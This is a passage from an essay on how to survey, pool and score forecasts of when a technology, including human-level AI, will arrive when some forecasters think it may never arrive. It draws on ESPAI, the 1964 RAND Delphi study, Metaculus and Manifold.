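After 2050 the fixed-year format gives lower probabilities, as it did in ESPAI, and the missing "never" option may be partly responsible. Before 2050 it gives higher probabilities, unlike in ESPAI. One likely reason is that the survey asked the fixed-year group directly whether such an AI system already existed in 2024, and a quarter of the public put the chance at 25% or more. People asked to name the year when the probability would reach 10% seldom named the current year. The direction of the gap therefore seems to depend on the topic and the years chosen, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't reliably make one format match the other.

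Only outcomes can show which format is more accurate; a later forecast may sound more cautious without being more accurate. Until there are enough outcomes, the case for fixed-year questions is that all respondents can answer them truthfully, whatever probability they give to the technology ever arriving. A survey that uses both formats should publish the results for each format separately as well as together, since a difference of 20 years between them is a measure of how firmly respondents hold their views.

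### Asking about arrival first

The two-step format separates a forecaster's doubt about whether the technology will arrive from her doubt about when. The result can be as short as the Forecasting Research Institute's pair of figures for AGI. Dreksler and colleagues came close to this format, but they asked about "never" after the dates and did not tell respondents to suppose arrival when giving the dates. A researcher who wrote "2050" for 50% might therefore have meant a 50% chance of arrival by 2050, or a 50% chance by 2050 if the technology ever arrives, the same two readings that divided LessWrong's readers.

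Asking first whether the technology will ever arrive makes it clear that the question about dates supposes it will. By the time the forecaster reaches the dates, she has recorded her doubt that the technology will arrive and has no reason to include it again. But somebody who has just answered "60%" may stick to it even if thinking about dates would have changed her mind. Researchers can measure this effect by reversing the order for half of the respondents.

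The first step should be to ask for a probability, because a yes-or-no question gives poor results. Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the AI researchers in their survey whether there was a possibility that AI systems able to suffer could ever become reality. A third said no, which taken literally means a probability of zero for every future date. Yet the lower quartile of the researchers' estimates that such systems would exist in 2100 was 10%, so at most about a quarter gave less than that. About 20 of them must have ruled out the possibility and then given it a chance of 10% or more. Presumably they took "a possibility" to mean a realistic one.

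Müller and Bostrom's respondents were similarly inconsistent. When asked which research approaches might contribute to an AI able to do most human jobs, 17.8% chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim". But only 1.2% ticked "never" when asked for the year by which there would be a 10% chance of such an AI existing. Some of those who chose "no method" may have skipped the question about dates, and some may have chosen it without much thought.

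Conditional dates are harder to estimate for a forecaster who thinks the technology is unlikely to arrive. If she gives it a 5% chance, she has to imagine a world very different from the one she expects, and her dates may be little more than guesses. But errors in these dates also matter less. Her unconditional probability of arrival by any given date must lie between 0% and 5%, so the errors can't change it by more than five percentage points. If she gives the technology a 0% chance, the survey should skip the dates.

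Errors in p matter more. If the forecaster for the invented technology rounds her 60% down to 50%, her probability for every date falls by a sixth. A respondent who has never thought about the question may also write "50%" to mean that she has no idea, and her answer will look the same as that of someone who considers the arguments evenly balanced.

The word "ever" also causes difficulty, because it covers millions of years and few people have views about technology on that scale. A question with a horizon such as 2100 is easier to answer, but a survey must also ask about "ever" to separate "later" from "never".

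### A recommended questionnaire

The following questionnaire combines two steps with fixed-year questions as a check. The survey should first define what counts as arrival and state any background conditions, then keep both the same throughout.

1. "How likely is the technology ever to arrive?"
2. "How likely is it to arrive within the next 50 years?"
3. "Suppose that it does arrive within the next 50 years. By when would it be 25% likely to have arrived? 50%? 75%?"
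4. "Now drop that assumption and count every possible future, including those in which it never arrives. How likely is it to arrive within 10 years? Within 25 years?"
5. "If you think it might never arrive, what is the most likely reason?"

For the last question, the survey can offer the main reasons the technology might never arrive: it is impossible, it is not worth building, people decide not to build it, or a catastrophe comes first. The answers indicate what evidence would change the forecast.

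The forecaster for the invented technology would answer 60% to the first question and 55% to the second. She would give conditional dates of 5, 12 and 23 years from now, and unconditional probabilities of 24% within 10 years and 43% within 25. From these answers, readers can work out that the technology has a 40% chance of never arriving and a 5% chance of arriving after year 50, along with several points on the curve before then.

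An online form can check the answers as she enters them:

- The probability of arrival within 50 years must not exceed the probability of eventual arrival.
- The three conditional dates must be in order, and none may fall outside the 50 years.
- The unconditional probabilities must rise with time and must not exceed the probability of arrival within 50 years.
- The conditional and unconditional answers must agree after multiplication by the probability of arrival within 50 years.

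The last check is the most useful, because it catches people who confuse the two kinds of forecast. Multiplying 55% by 25%, 50% and 75% gives unconditional probabilities of 14% by year 5, 28% by year 12 and 41% by year 23. Her answer for year 10 should therefore lie between 14% and 28%, and her answer for year 25 between 41% and 55%, as both do. If she had answered 43% for year 10, she would have failed the check. That is her correct *conditional* probability for that year, so she would probably still have been assuming that the technology would arrive. The check works whatever the shape of her curve.

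When a forecaster's answers conflict, the form should show her what they imply and let her decide which to change. A message might read, "Your answers imply a 24% chance within 10 years, but you entered 43%. Which is closer to your view?" Discrepancies of a few percentage points are probably rounding and can stand. The researchers should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones, so that others can see how many people needed the correction. They should be reluctant to exclude people whose answers still conflict, because doing so may remove mostly those who doubt that the technology will arrive.

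The full questionnaire requires seven numbers and a reason, which is reasonable for one or two important technologies but too much for a survey like ESPAI that covers dozens of milestones. A shorter version can collect three probabilities: arrival within 20 years, arrival within 50 years, and never. The form can subtract the 50-year and "never" answers from 100%, show the remainder as the chance of a later arrival, and reject any pair that adds up to more than 100%. The invented forecaster would enter 38%, 55% and 40%, leaving 5% for arrival after year 50.

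## How should answers be combined when some forecasters say never?

Experts on a panel rarely agree on whether a technology will arrive at all. Pooling, which combines several forecasters' distributions into one, is awkward when some forecasters give dates and others answer "never". Gordon and Helmer faced this problem in their 1964 Delphi study for the RAND Corporation, and in one respect they handled it better than most of their successors.

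### The 1964 charts

Gordon and Helmer's 82 respondents sat on six panels, each of which filled in four questionnaires about two months apart. In the second round, the science panel's experts considered 49 possible breakthroughs, dividing 100% among several periods according to how likely each breakthrough was to happen in each period. Gordon and Helmer then worked out roughly when each expert's cumulative probability reached 50%, and called this her 50% year. For example, an expert who put 30% on the first ten years, 40% on the next ten and 30% on anything later would have a 50% year about 15 years away.

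They put these years in order and reported the median and the quartiles. For reliable weather forecasts, the first median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the panel expected even odds before 1972 and another quarter expected them only after 1988. The final charts showed each forecast as a bar from the lower to the upper quartile, with a peak at the median. The axis was compressed after 2020 and ended at "never".

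| Forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide commercial transport by rocket | 1985 | 2000 | never |
| Direct link between brain and computer (science panel) | 1990 | 2020 | never |
| Education by recording information on the brain | 1997 | 2600 | never |
| Military force on the Moon | 1999 | never | never |

This works because a median or quartile depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" ranks after every year, so nobody has to assign it a date.

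An expert has no 50% year if she gives the technology less than a 50% chance of ever arriving, so an entry of "never" in the charts doesn't mean that the panel thought the technology impossible. The median for the Moon force therefore shows that about half the panel gave such a force less than a 50% chance of ever existing, and some of them may have given it a 40% chance.

Gordon and Helmer called the charted dates "break-even" dates, for which there is an equal expectation that the event will happen "before or after it". Read literally, this definition leaves out the possibility that the event never happens, so it gives the conditional median, while the calculation from interval probabilities gives the unconditional one. The literal definition also can't produce the charts, because "never" would hardly have appeared in them if everyone who gave a technology even a 1% chance of arriving had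 supplied a conditional median.

When p is close to one half, the median can switch between a date and "never". In the third questionnaire, the science panel read that a majority thought control of gravity would probably never happen. In the final chart, the median was a year no later than 2100, though the upper quartile was still "never". Each panel completed about 15 questionnaires per round, so two or three experts could have caused the switch by changing their minds slightly or by dropping out.

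Vague wording produced some of the "never" answers. The automation panel first considered when computing machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the upper quartile moved to 2025. When they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer the questions, it moved to 2000. So before combining dates with "never", it is worth checking that everyone was forecasting the same thing.

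The weapons panel gave both conditional and unconditional forecasts. It first dated each weapon twice, once assuming that current policy continued and once assuming a crash programme. In the last round, the experts had to allow for their doubts about whether there would be a crash programme. Their new dates should have fallen between the earlier two, but for a few weapons the median was later than both. Gordon and Helmer thought the experts might have changed their minds, but considered it more likely that the experts had at first tacitly assumed a decision to go ahead with the weapon. If so, the earlier dates were conditional on that decision, and the later ones included the chance that nobody would make it.

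The weapons panel proposed 58 systems, but Gordon and Helmer eventually left 26 of them off the charts because most of the panel thought them too unlikely to be feasible in the foreseeable future, too ineffective, or both. The charts therefore understate how often the experts said "never" about their original ideas.

### Leaving "never" out

The later survey by Müller and Bostrom also let respondents say "never", but its averages exclude those answers. The 170 respondents could choose any year up to 5000 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI able to do most human jobs, or tick "never". Müller and Bostrom published the number of "never" answers separately. The last column of the table shows where the middle answer falls among the dated answers when the "never" answers are included, assuming that everyone answered.

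| Probability | "Never" | Published mean | Published median | Position of the middle answer among the dated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2036 | 2022 | 51st percentile |
| 50% | 7 | 2081 | 2040 | 52nd percentile |
| 90% | 28 | 2183 | 2075 | 60th percentile |

The first two medians would hardly change. At the 90% level, 142 people gave dates, and the median of all 170 answers is about the 86th earliest date, which is the 60th percentile of those dates. The published figures don't include that percentile, so readers know only that the corrected median is no earlier than 2075. It could be much later, because the dates had a standard deviation of almost 400 years.

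The mean can't be corrected in the same way. If each "never" at the 90% level counts as the year 5000, the last year on the form, the mean rises from 2183 to 2647. If each counts as 3000, the mean is 2318. There is no reason to prefer either substitute, and the result depends mostly on which one the researcher picks.

The ticks also contain information about p that is lost in the averages. A tick at 90% means only that p is below 90%, so if everyone answered consistently, the 170 respondents divide as follows.

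| "Never" ticked at | People | Probability of eventual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| No level | 142 | 90% or more |
| 90% only | 21 | 50% to 90% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 10% to 50% |
| All three levels | 2 | below 10% |

The average p is 82% if everyone is given their lowest possible value and 96% if everyone is given their highest. The group's average probability of "never" was therefore between 4% and 18%, on the survey's assumption that no major disruption to science occurred. The true range may be wider, since some of the 142 may have assumed the technology would arrive when they gave their dates.

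If a survey has no "never" option, researchers have to guess who meant it. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and let them type any number of years. The researchers read anything above 5,000 years as "never", which was sensible because some respondents explained in the comments that their extreme answers meant "never". But the researchers then discarded these answers because they could not analyse them numerically.

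The survey had 164 complete responses, and the number of people whose answers counted as "never" depended on how much the AI systems had to be able to do.

| AI can do | People who said "never" |
|---|---|
| 50% of human tasks, using specialised systems | 5 |
| 90% of human tasks, using specialised systems | 6 |
| 90% of human tasks, using one broadly capable system | 8 |
| 99% of human tasks, with either kind of system | 15 |

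Discarding them therefore removes 3% of the respondents from the easiest scenario and 9% from the hardest. This makes every curve too optimistic, but it affects the hard scenarios more, so the scenarios look closer together than the respondents thought they were. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since a wait of 4,900 years counts as a date and one of 5,100 years doesn't.

The problem is worst when most respondents doubt the technology will arrive. *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* reports 140 responses to a 2017 survey by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. For most questions, it gives a mean, a median and the number of people who answered "Later/Never". Three very different questions have the same median.

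| Milestone | Median | "Later/Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles cover half of highway miles | 2030 | 5 |
| Computers use most of the energy consumed in the US | 2030 | 40 |
| AI raises the median income of US workers by 15% | 2030 | 71 |

On the question about income, 71 of the 140 respondents chose "Later/Never", so that must be the median answer. If some people skipped the question, the majority was even larger. The median of 2030 describes at most 69 people, all of whom expected the rise in income. A reader who compared only the medians would think the respondents were as confident about the rise in income as about self-driving vehicles. Readers can see the difference because MIT IDE also published the counts.

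Large national surveys usually ask each respondent to pick a period. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run such surveys since the 1970s. In 2019 it asked thousands of experts when each of 702 developments would be technically realised somewhere in the world. They chose one answer from a list that began with "already realised" and continued mostly in five-year steps. NISTEP later invited researchers to join its twelfth survey, which covered about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055 (*第12回科学技術予測調査*, 2024).

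With a form like this, researchers can place "will not be realised" after the latest period, as in the 1964 charts. Suppose 35 of 100 respondents choose a period up to 2035, 10 choose 2036–2040, 15 choose 2041–2045, and 40 choose "will not be realised". The median answer is then 2041–2045. If the researchers count only the 60 people who chose a period, the median moves to 2035 or earlier, even though no one's forecast has changed.

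Leaving "never" out of the summary can also change later answers in a Delphi study. NISTEP showed the 2019 respondents the first-round results and asked them to reconsider, to bring the answers closer together. Doubters who saw a summary without "never" would think that nearly everybody expected the technology, and some might give in and name a date. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, 2022) found problems with how such surveys summarise numerical answers between rounds and how they report the final ones. The surveys also seldom asked respondents for their reasons. The 1964 study did better by sharing reasons with respondents. For instance, its science panel learned that a minority expected the correction of hereditary defects to come after 2000 or never, because doctors would have to treat an embryo they could not reach.

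### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

Researchers who have a whole probability curve for each forecaster can combine the curves in two ways. They can pick a probability, such as 50%, and average the years in which the curves reach it, or they can pick a year and average the probabilities that the curves give for it. The two methods produce different forecasts, and only averaging probabilities works when some forecasters say "never", because those forecasters give no year to average.

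Suppose researchers pool the forecaster for the invented technology with a colleague who is certain of arrival and expects an average wait of 39 years. The colleague's 75% date is 54 years away, but the first forecaster has no 75% date because her p is only 60%. If the researchers count her answer as infinite, the average date is infinite too, however many other forecasters give dates. They can avoid this by averaging the probabilities of arrival instead. The pooled probability is 64% after 50 years, 75% after about 92 and 76% after 100. It levels off at 80%, halfway between the two values of p.

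Very large answers distort the mean number of years almost as much as "never" does. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the mean wait for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski, and the median was 70. Seventy per cent of the answers lay between 20 and 200 years. A few respondents can cause a gap this large between the mean and the median. If 99 respondents answer 70 years and one answers 78 million, the mean is about 780,000.

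Researchers who average probabilities still have to choose a kind of average. An advantage of the ordinary mean is that a minority who say "never" lower the pooled p in proportion to their number. But the mean barely changes with differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. If the first forecaster's probability were ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the mean would fall only to about 5%.

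The geometric mean of the odds reacts much more strongly, dropping from 3.2% to 1.0% in the same example, and some statisticians recommend it for that reason. However, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, and if someone else answers 100%, the pooled probability is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could have replaced these answers with less extreme values, but the result would have depended heavily on the values he chose, so he didn't use this method for his main forecast.

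He chose the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the dates for each probability. He suspected that this was a theorem but had not seen a proof. For an odd number of forecasters, it can be proved by counting. The median probability for 2060 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the forecasters give 2060 at least 50%. In that case, more than half of them have a 50% date of 2060 or earlier, so the median date is no later than 2060. The argument works for any year and any probability, even if some of the dates are "never". With an even number, the two middle answers may be a year and "never", which can't be sensibly averaged.

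The median can hide the views of a large minority. Suppose that six of eleven forecasters are certain the technology will arrive by 2100 and five are certain it never will. The median probability for 2100 is 100%, and the mean is 55%. The ESPAI answers about occupations showed a similar pattern. For 2500, Adamczewski found that most respondents' curves were near 100%, but enough were far lower to keep the mean well below the median. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities, and a minority of optimists pulled the mean above the median.

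He had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement on the mean. For a technology that may never arrive, the mean seems the better default because the median is liable to leave out the doubters, although the mean also lets optimists influence the early years. With either, it helps to show the spread of opinion. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves, which runs from 25% to 100% for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2103. Earlier charts of the survey instead showed a 95% confidence interval for the mean. It was much narrower because it measured how precisely the survey had estimated the average, and casual readers could easily have mistaken it for the range of opinion.

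### Curves that always reach 100%

A survey usually collects only three points per person, so researchers have to fit a curve to each person's points before pooling. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) established the method for ESPAI's first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They fitted a gamma curve, a flexible shape often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the medians from the result.

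Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so a respondent who thinks the technology might never arrive gets a curve on which it certainly does. If a survey asks the forecaster for the invented technology about 10, 20 and 50 years, as ESPAI did for occupations in 2023, the gamma curve that best fits her answers by the same least-squares method gives the probabilities below.

| Years from now | Her probability | Gamma curve |
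|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 25% |
| 20 | 38% | 36% |
| 50 | 55% | 56% |
| 100 | 60% | 73% |
| 200 | 60% | 89% |

The curve is within about two percentage points of all three answers, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data that it misrepresents her forecast. After 200 years it overstates her probability by 29 points. It also gives a date by which the technology has a 75% chance of arriving, although her own probability never reaches 75%.

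Adamczewski had a different criticism of the gamma curve. It generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and sometimes it matched two and missed the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He tried several alternatives, including curves he designed to go through every point exactly, and found that the choice of curve made hardly any difference to the pooled forecast.

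This is reassuring about the years the survey covered, where any curve has to stay near the answers, but much less so about "never". The alternatives he names are all ordinary probability distributions, so they too assume that the technology will eventually arrive. His comparison didn't include a curve that levels off below 100%, and three dated points can't determine where it should level off. To draw one, researchers need to ask each respondent for p, fit the curve to that respondent's conditional probabilities, and multiply it by p. If they haven't asked for p, they can avoid most of the problem by not publishing pooled dates far beyond the last year in the question.

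Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code to analyse future rounds of ESPAI. Anyone comparing a later round with the earlier ones should therefore check whether each used the mean or the median. A change of method could shift the pooled date even if every respondent gave the same answers.

### Pooling arrival and timing separately

Asking forecasters separately for p and for conditional dates supplies the missing information, but it creates two new ways to combine their answers wrongly.

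Suppose forecaster A gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving and is sure that, if it does, it will come in 2040. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and is sure that, if it does arrive, it will come in 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives the last row of this table.

| | 2040 | 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Pool | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The pool gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving, including a 45% chance of arriving in 2040. Conditional on arrival, the pooled probability of 2040 is therefore 90%. Averaging the two conditional dates would give 2070, a year in which neither forecaster thinks the technology could arrive.

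Averaging the dates goes wrong because it gives A and B equal weight in the futures where the technology arrives. A reader may trust them equally at first, but A considered arrival nine times as likely as B did, so arrival would be strong evidence in favour of A. The pool accounts for this automatically. In general, an average of forecasters' conditional curves should weight each curve in proportion to that forecaster's p.

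Equal weights can be reasonable if B knows as much as A about how long the work would take and doubts only whether anyone will pay for it. A reader might then combine a 50% chance of arrival with an even split between 2040 and 2100, which gives 25% for 2040 instead of 45%, and still nothing for 2070. That is a legitimate judgement about expertise, but 25% is no longer the average of A's and B's probabilities for 2040, so a survey that reports it should explain the choice.

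The other mistake is to multiply two medians. Suppose three experts in a survey each estimate the probability that a technology will ever arrive, and the probability that it will arrive by 2050 if it ever does. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives that expert's unconditional probability of arrival by 2050.

| | Ever arrives | By 2050, if it ever arrives | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 20% | 18% |
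| Second expert | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Third expert | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 60% | 60% | 18% |

The median of the three experts' unconditional probabilities for 2050 is 18%, but a reader who saw only the two published medians would multiply 60% by 60% and conclude that the typical expert gives 36%. Multiplying means also gives too high a figure here: the average of the three unconditional probabilities is 24%, while the product of the average answers to the two questions is 32%.

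The error can also go the other way. If the three pairs of answers were 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the product of the medians would be 25%, but the median of the products would be 45%. Multiplying the medians gives the correct median if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person is then in the middle each time. That may be roughly true when the people who are most confident of arrival also expect it soonest, but readers can't check it from the medians.

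The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 derived from the Forecasting Research Institute's two medians relies on the same shortcut, so the median of the experts' own unconditional probabilities could be higher or lower. To find it, someone with the individual answers would have to calculate each expert's probability of AGI by 2050 before taking the median.

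## How can these forecasts be scored, and how have past ones turned out?

A question about whether a technology will *ever* arrive can resolve only to "yes", because no amount of waiting can prove that it never will. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore answer 100%, whatever she believes. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, discourages such questions. Under its *Guidance for running a market*, moderators may exclude a market from the rankings if it can never resolve or could resolve only one way.

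Adding a horizon makes the question scorable. "Will it arrive by 2060?" resolves to "no" at the end of 2060 if the technology has not arrived, even if it appears in 2061. But the score tests only the probability of arrival by the horizon. With a horizon of 50 years, the forecaster for the invented technology gets a score for her 55% probability of arrival by then, but not for p, her 60% probability that it ever arrives. Someone who agreed with her about the first 50 years but was certain the technology would arrive eventually would always get the same score.

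### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the technology arrives by the horizon and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This logarithm is negative, so many researchers reverse its sign. The figures below use the reversed sign, so lower scores are better under both rules.

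Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating what she really believes. Some plausible rules are not. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another forecasting site, describes a rule that awards the probability given to the correct outcome, so that higher is better. This rule rewards exaggeration. Someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six should say 17%, but she would average 0.72 points for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5%.

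Suppose Erin and Frank forecast the same technology. They agree that if it arrives by 2060, it is as likely to come before 2040 as after. But Erin gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2060, and Frank gives it 40%.

| | Erin | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if it arrives by 2060 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Probability of arrival by 2060 | 90% | 40% |
| Brier score if it doesn't arrive | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't arrive | 2.30 | 0.51 |
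| Brier score if it arrives | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic score if it arrives | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The technology doesn't arrive, so Erin and Frank's conditional forecasts are void and receive no score. Because they gave the same dates, publishing only those dates would have left no record that they disagreed. The dates would also have received the same score if the technology had arrived. Only their probabilities of arrival can show who was closer.

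Frank's better score doesn't prove that he is the better forecaster, because outcomes that Erin correctly considers 10% likely will still happen one time in ten. But the difference between their logarithmic scores does measure how much the result favours him. Frank gave no arrival a 60% chance and Erin gave it 10%, so he considered the actual outcome six times as likely, and the difference, 1.79, is the natural logarithm of six. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Frank's view by six to one.

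The two rules differ most for forecasters who are certain and wrong. If Erin had said 100%, her Brier score would have been 1, the worst possible, and her logarithmic score would have been infinite. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

### Scoring a whole curve

A forecaster who gives a probability for every year deserves credit for getting the date right, but if the technology hasn't arrived by the horizon, there is no date to score her forecast against. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem for medical studies that end before every patient has had the event. It combines all the probability beyond the end of the study into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score.

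If the technology arrives in year t, before the horizon H, the logarithmic score is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the density of the forecast at t, roughly the probability given to that year. If it doesn't arrive by H, the score is −ln(1 − F(H)), which depends only on the total probability given to arrival after H or never.

This rule suits forecasts made in two steps. The density f(t) equals the probability of arrival by the horizon multiplied by the conditional density g(t), so

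−ln f(t) = −ln F(H) − ln g(t).

The first term on the right is the score for the forecast probability of arrival, and the second is the score for the forecast date. If the technology never arrives, the forecaster is scored only on the probability. Researchers lose nothing by scoring the probability and the date separately, provided that they score both.

Another option is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every date up to the horizon. The next table applies both rules, with a 50-year horizon, to the forecaster of the invented technology and to the colleague who is certain it will arrive but expects an average wait of 39 years.

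| Outcome | Score | p = 60%, average wait 20 years | p = 100%, average wait 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival within 50 years | Logarithmic | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| No arrival within 50 years | CRPS | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Arrival in year 14 | Logarithmic | 4.21 | 4.02 |
| Arrival in year 14 | CRPS | 11.1 | 8.5 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The forecaster who doubted the technology would arrive scores better if it doesn't, and her colleague scores better if it arrives in year 14.

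The CRPS can give a good score to a forecaster who wrongly rules out "never". Suppose a third forecaster is certain that the technology will arrive at the end of year 49, and it doesn't arrive. Her Brier score is zero for each of the first 49 years and 1 for the last, so her CRPS is only 1, far better than the 8.4 of the forecaster who gave a 40% chance of "never". Her prediction counts as only a year off because Jonkers and colleagues' version of the CRPS treats every outcome after the horizon as if it lay at the horizon. Her logarithmic score would be infinite. For a technology that may never arrive, it seems wise to publish the Brier or logarithmic score for arrival by the horizon alongside any CRPS.

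Neither score can distinguish forecasts that differ only after the horizon. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores can at best identify the true curve over the observable period.

Medical researchers also have patients who leave a study at different times. The standard correction gives more weight to events that observers could easily have missed. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes how researchers adapted the Brier score in this way. The method assumes that, among patients with the same known characteristics, the reason for leaving is unrelated to how soon the event would have come. A forecasting site that dropped questions about stalled technologies would violate that assumption.

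*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four standard scores to censored data and proves them proper under certain conditions. But Jonkers and colleagues point out that some scores of this kind need weights based on the true distribution of event times, which nobody knows. When they calculated the weights from the forecast being scored, a wrong forecast sometimes scored better than the true one. Such weights are unnecessary if every question is scored at the same horizon, fixed in advance.

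Survival researchers have traditionally relied on concordance, a simpler measure of whether a model ranks cases in the right order. It would be a poor test here because it ignores how large the probabilities are. If a forecaster halved all her probabilities, she would be far more doubtful that anything would arrive, but her ranking and her concordance would stay the same.

### How Metaculus and Manifold handle non-arrival

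Metaculus lets question writers choose whether the range of dates for a "when" question is open or closed at each end. If the upper bound is closed, forecasters must put all their probability on dates within the range, so they can't express any doubt that the event will happen by the last date. If it is open, they can put some probability beyond that date. For example, the question "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" had an upper bound of March 29, 2022, and resolved as later than that date. The booster first flew in April 2023, but forecasts would have received the same score if it had never flown.

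Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. If the event happens within the question's date range, the score is based on the probability density the forecaster gave to the date it happened. If it hasn't happened by the upper bound, the score is based on the total probability the forecaster placed beyond the bound, as on a yes-or-no question. Jonkers and colleagues would score this case the same way. On actual yes-or-no questions, Metaculus rescales the score so that a 50% forecast earns zero and higher is better. Erin would get −232 and Frank about +26 if they never changed their forecasts.

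Metaculus collects conditional forecasts by linking two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" and a "child". It asks forecasters for the probability that the child resolves "yes" if the parent resolves "yes", and the probability if the parent resolves "no". The parent could be "Will the technology arrive by 2060?" and the child "Will it arrive by 2040?" If the technology hasn't arrived by the end of 2060, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed arrival, leaving it unscored. The parent is also a separate question, so Metaculus still scores the forecasts people made on it.

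Manifold's FAQ doesn't list a market type for dates, but somebody who wants to ask "when" can create a multiple-choice market. The answers can be periods whose probabilities add up to 100%, with "later or never" as the last. They can also be independent questions such as "by 2040" and "by 2060", which would both be correct if the technology arrived in 2035.

A numeric market can also use years as its values, but the year it displays is easy to misread. An older Manifold help page advises creators who are unsure of the maximum to choose a reasonable one and say that anything higher will resolve to it, so "never" would count as the last year of the range. According to Manifold's developer documentation, the site converts the market's probability into a number by going that fraction of the way from the minimum to the maximum. If traders' payouts follow the same scale, the displayed year should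 be close to the mean arrival year, with "never" and any year past the maximum counted as the maximum. With a range from 2026 to 2076, traders who shared the beliefs of the invented technology's forecaster would push the market to about 2057. Many readers would probably mistake that for her median, which is 2062.

Conditional markets are harder to run on Manifold. When a condition fails, the natural result is to cancel the market and return everyone's stakes, but only moderators and staff can do this. According to the FAQ, creators should not count on cancellation, and it hurts bettors, who could have used their play money elsewhere. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving by the horizon, a trader who corrects a bad conditional price has a 90% chance of getting nothing for it.

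Market creators can avoid cancellation by offering "by 2040", "2041 to 2060" and "later or never" as outcomes in a single market. If the prices are 20%, 30% and 50%, the probability of arrival by 2040, conditional on arrival by 2060, is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. The market always resolves, and traders who bet on "later or never" get paid if they were right.

### The bias from scoring only what has arrived

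When forecasters predict arrival dates, the questions about technologies that arrive early resolve first. Scoring only the resolved questions makes forecasters seem to have predicted arrivals too late, even if their forecasts were perfect.

If a forecaster knew the true probabilities for 100 technologies exactly like the one in the invented example, her conditional median for each would be 13.9 years.

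| Years since the forecasts | Technologies that have arrived | Their average wait | Share that came before her conditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 4.6 years | 100% |
| 20 | 38 | 8.4 years | 79% |
| 50 | 55 | 15.5 years | 54% |

Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 technologies a 24% chance of arriving within ten years, and 24 of them did. An evaluator should compare the results for all 100 with her forecast for year 10, which they match. All 24 arrived before her median date, so an evaluator who looked only at those might advise her to bring her dates forward by a decade or more, which would make her forecasts worse.

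Yes-or-no questions have a similar bias, because they can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The site averages a forecaster's scores over the time a question is open. Suppose such a question is scheduled to stay open for ten years. If the landing came after one year and the average stopped there, the first year's forecasts would determine the whole score, whereas they would count for only a tenth if there were no landing. A forecaster could exploit this by predicting close to 100% at first and lowering her forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus gives everyone a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. As a result, someone who correctly predicts an early arrival may find her score disappointingly small.

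Collecting failures produces the opposite bias. Manheimer's list of broken promises by fusion companies, for instance, can contain only dates that were too early.

### What became of the 1964 forecasts

Gordon and Helmer summarised most of their Delphi study with dates by which events were 50% likely to have happened. Scoring a single forecast of this kind at its date isn't informative, because the Brier score for 50% is 0.25 whether or not the event has happened. But in a large group of good forecasts, about half the events should have happened by their dates.

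The science panel's chart lists 31 possible breakthroughs in order of their median dates, and the first 19 have medians of 2000 or earlier. At least six of these had clearly arrived by 2000: useful desalination, simple contraception, new lightweight materials, organ transplants, artificial organs, and widely accessible central stores of data. At least three had clearly not arrived: fusion power, general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases, and affordable control of regional weather. Whether the other ten had arrived depends on the meaning of phrases such as "reliable weather forecasts". So between 6 and 16 of the 19 had arrived by 2000, which is compatible with good forecasting but doesn't demonstrate it.

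The next table lists some of the forecasts, from the near future to "never". Gordon and Helmer set no detailed rules for deciding whether an event had happened, so the last column is a judgement about the state of the world in 2026.

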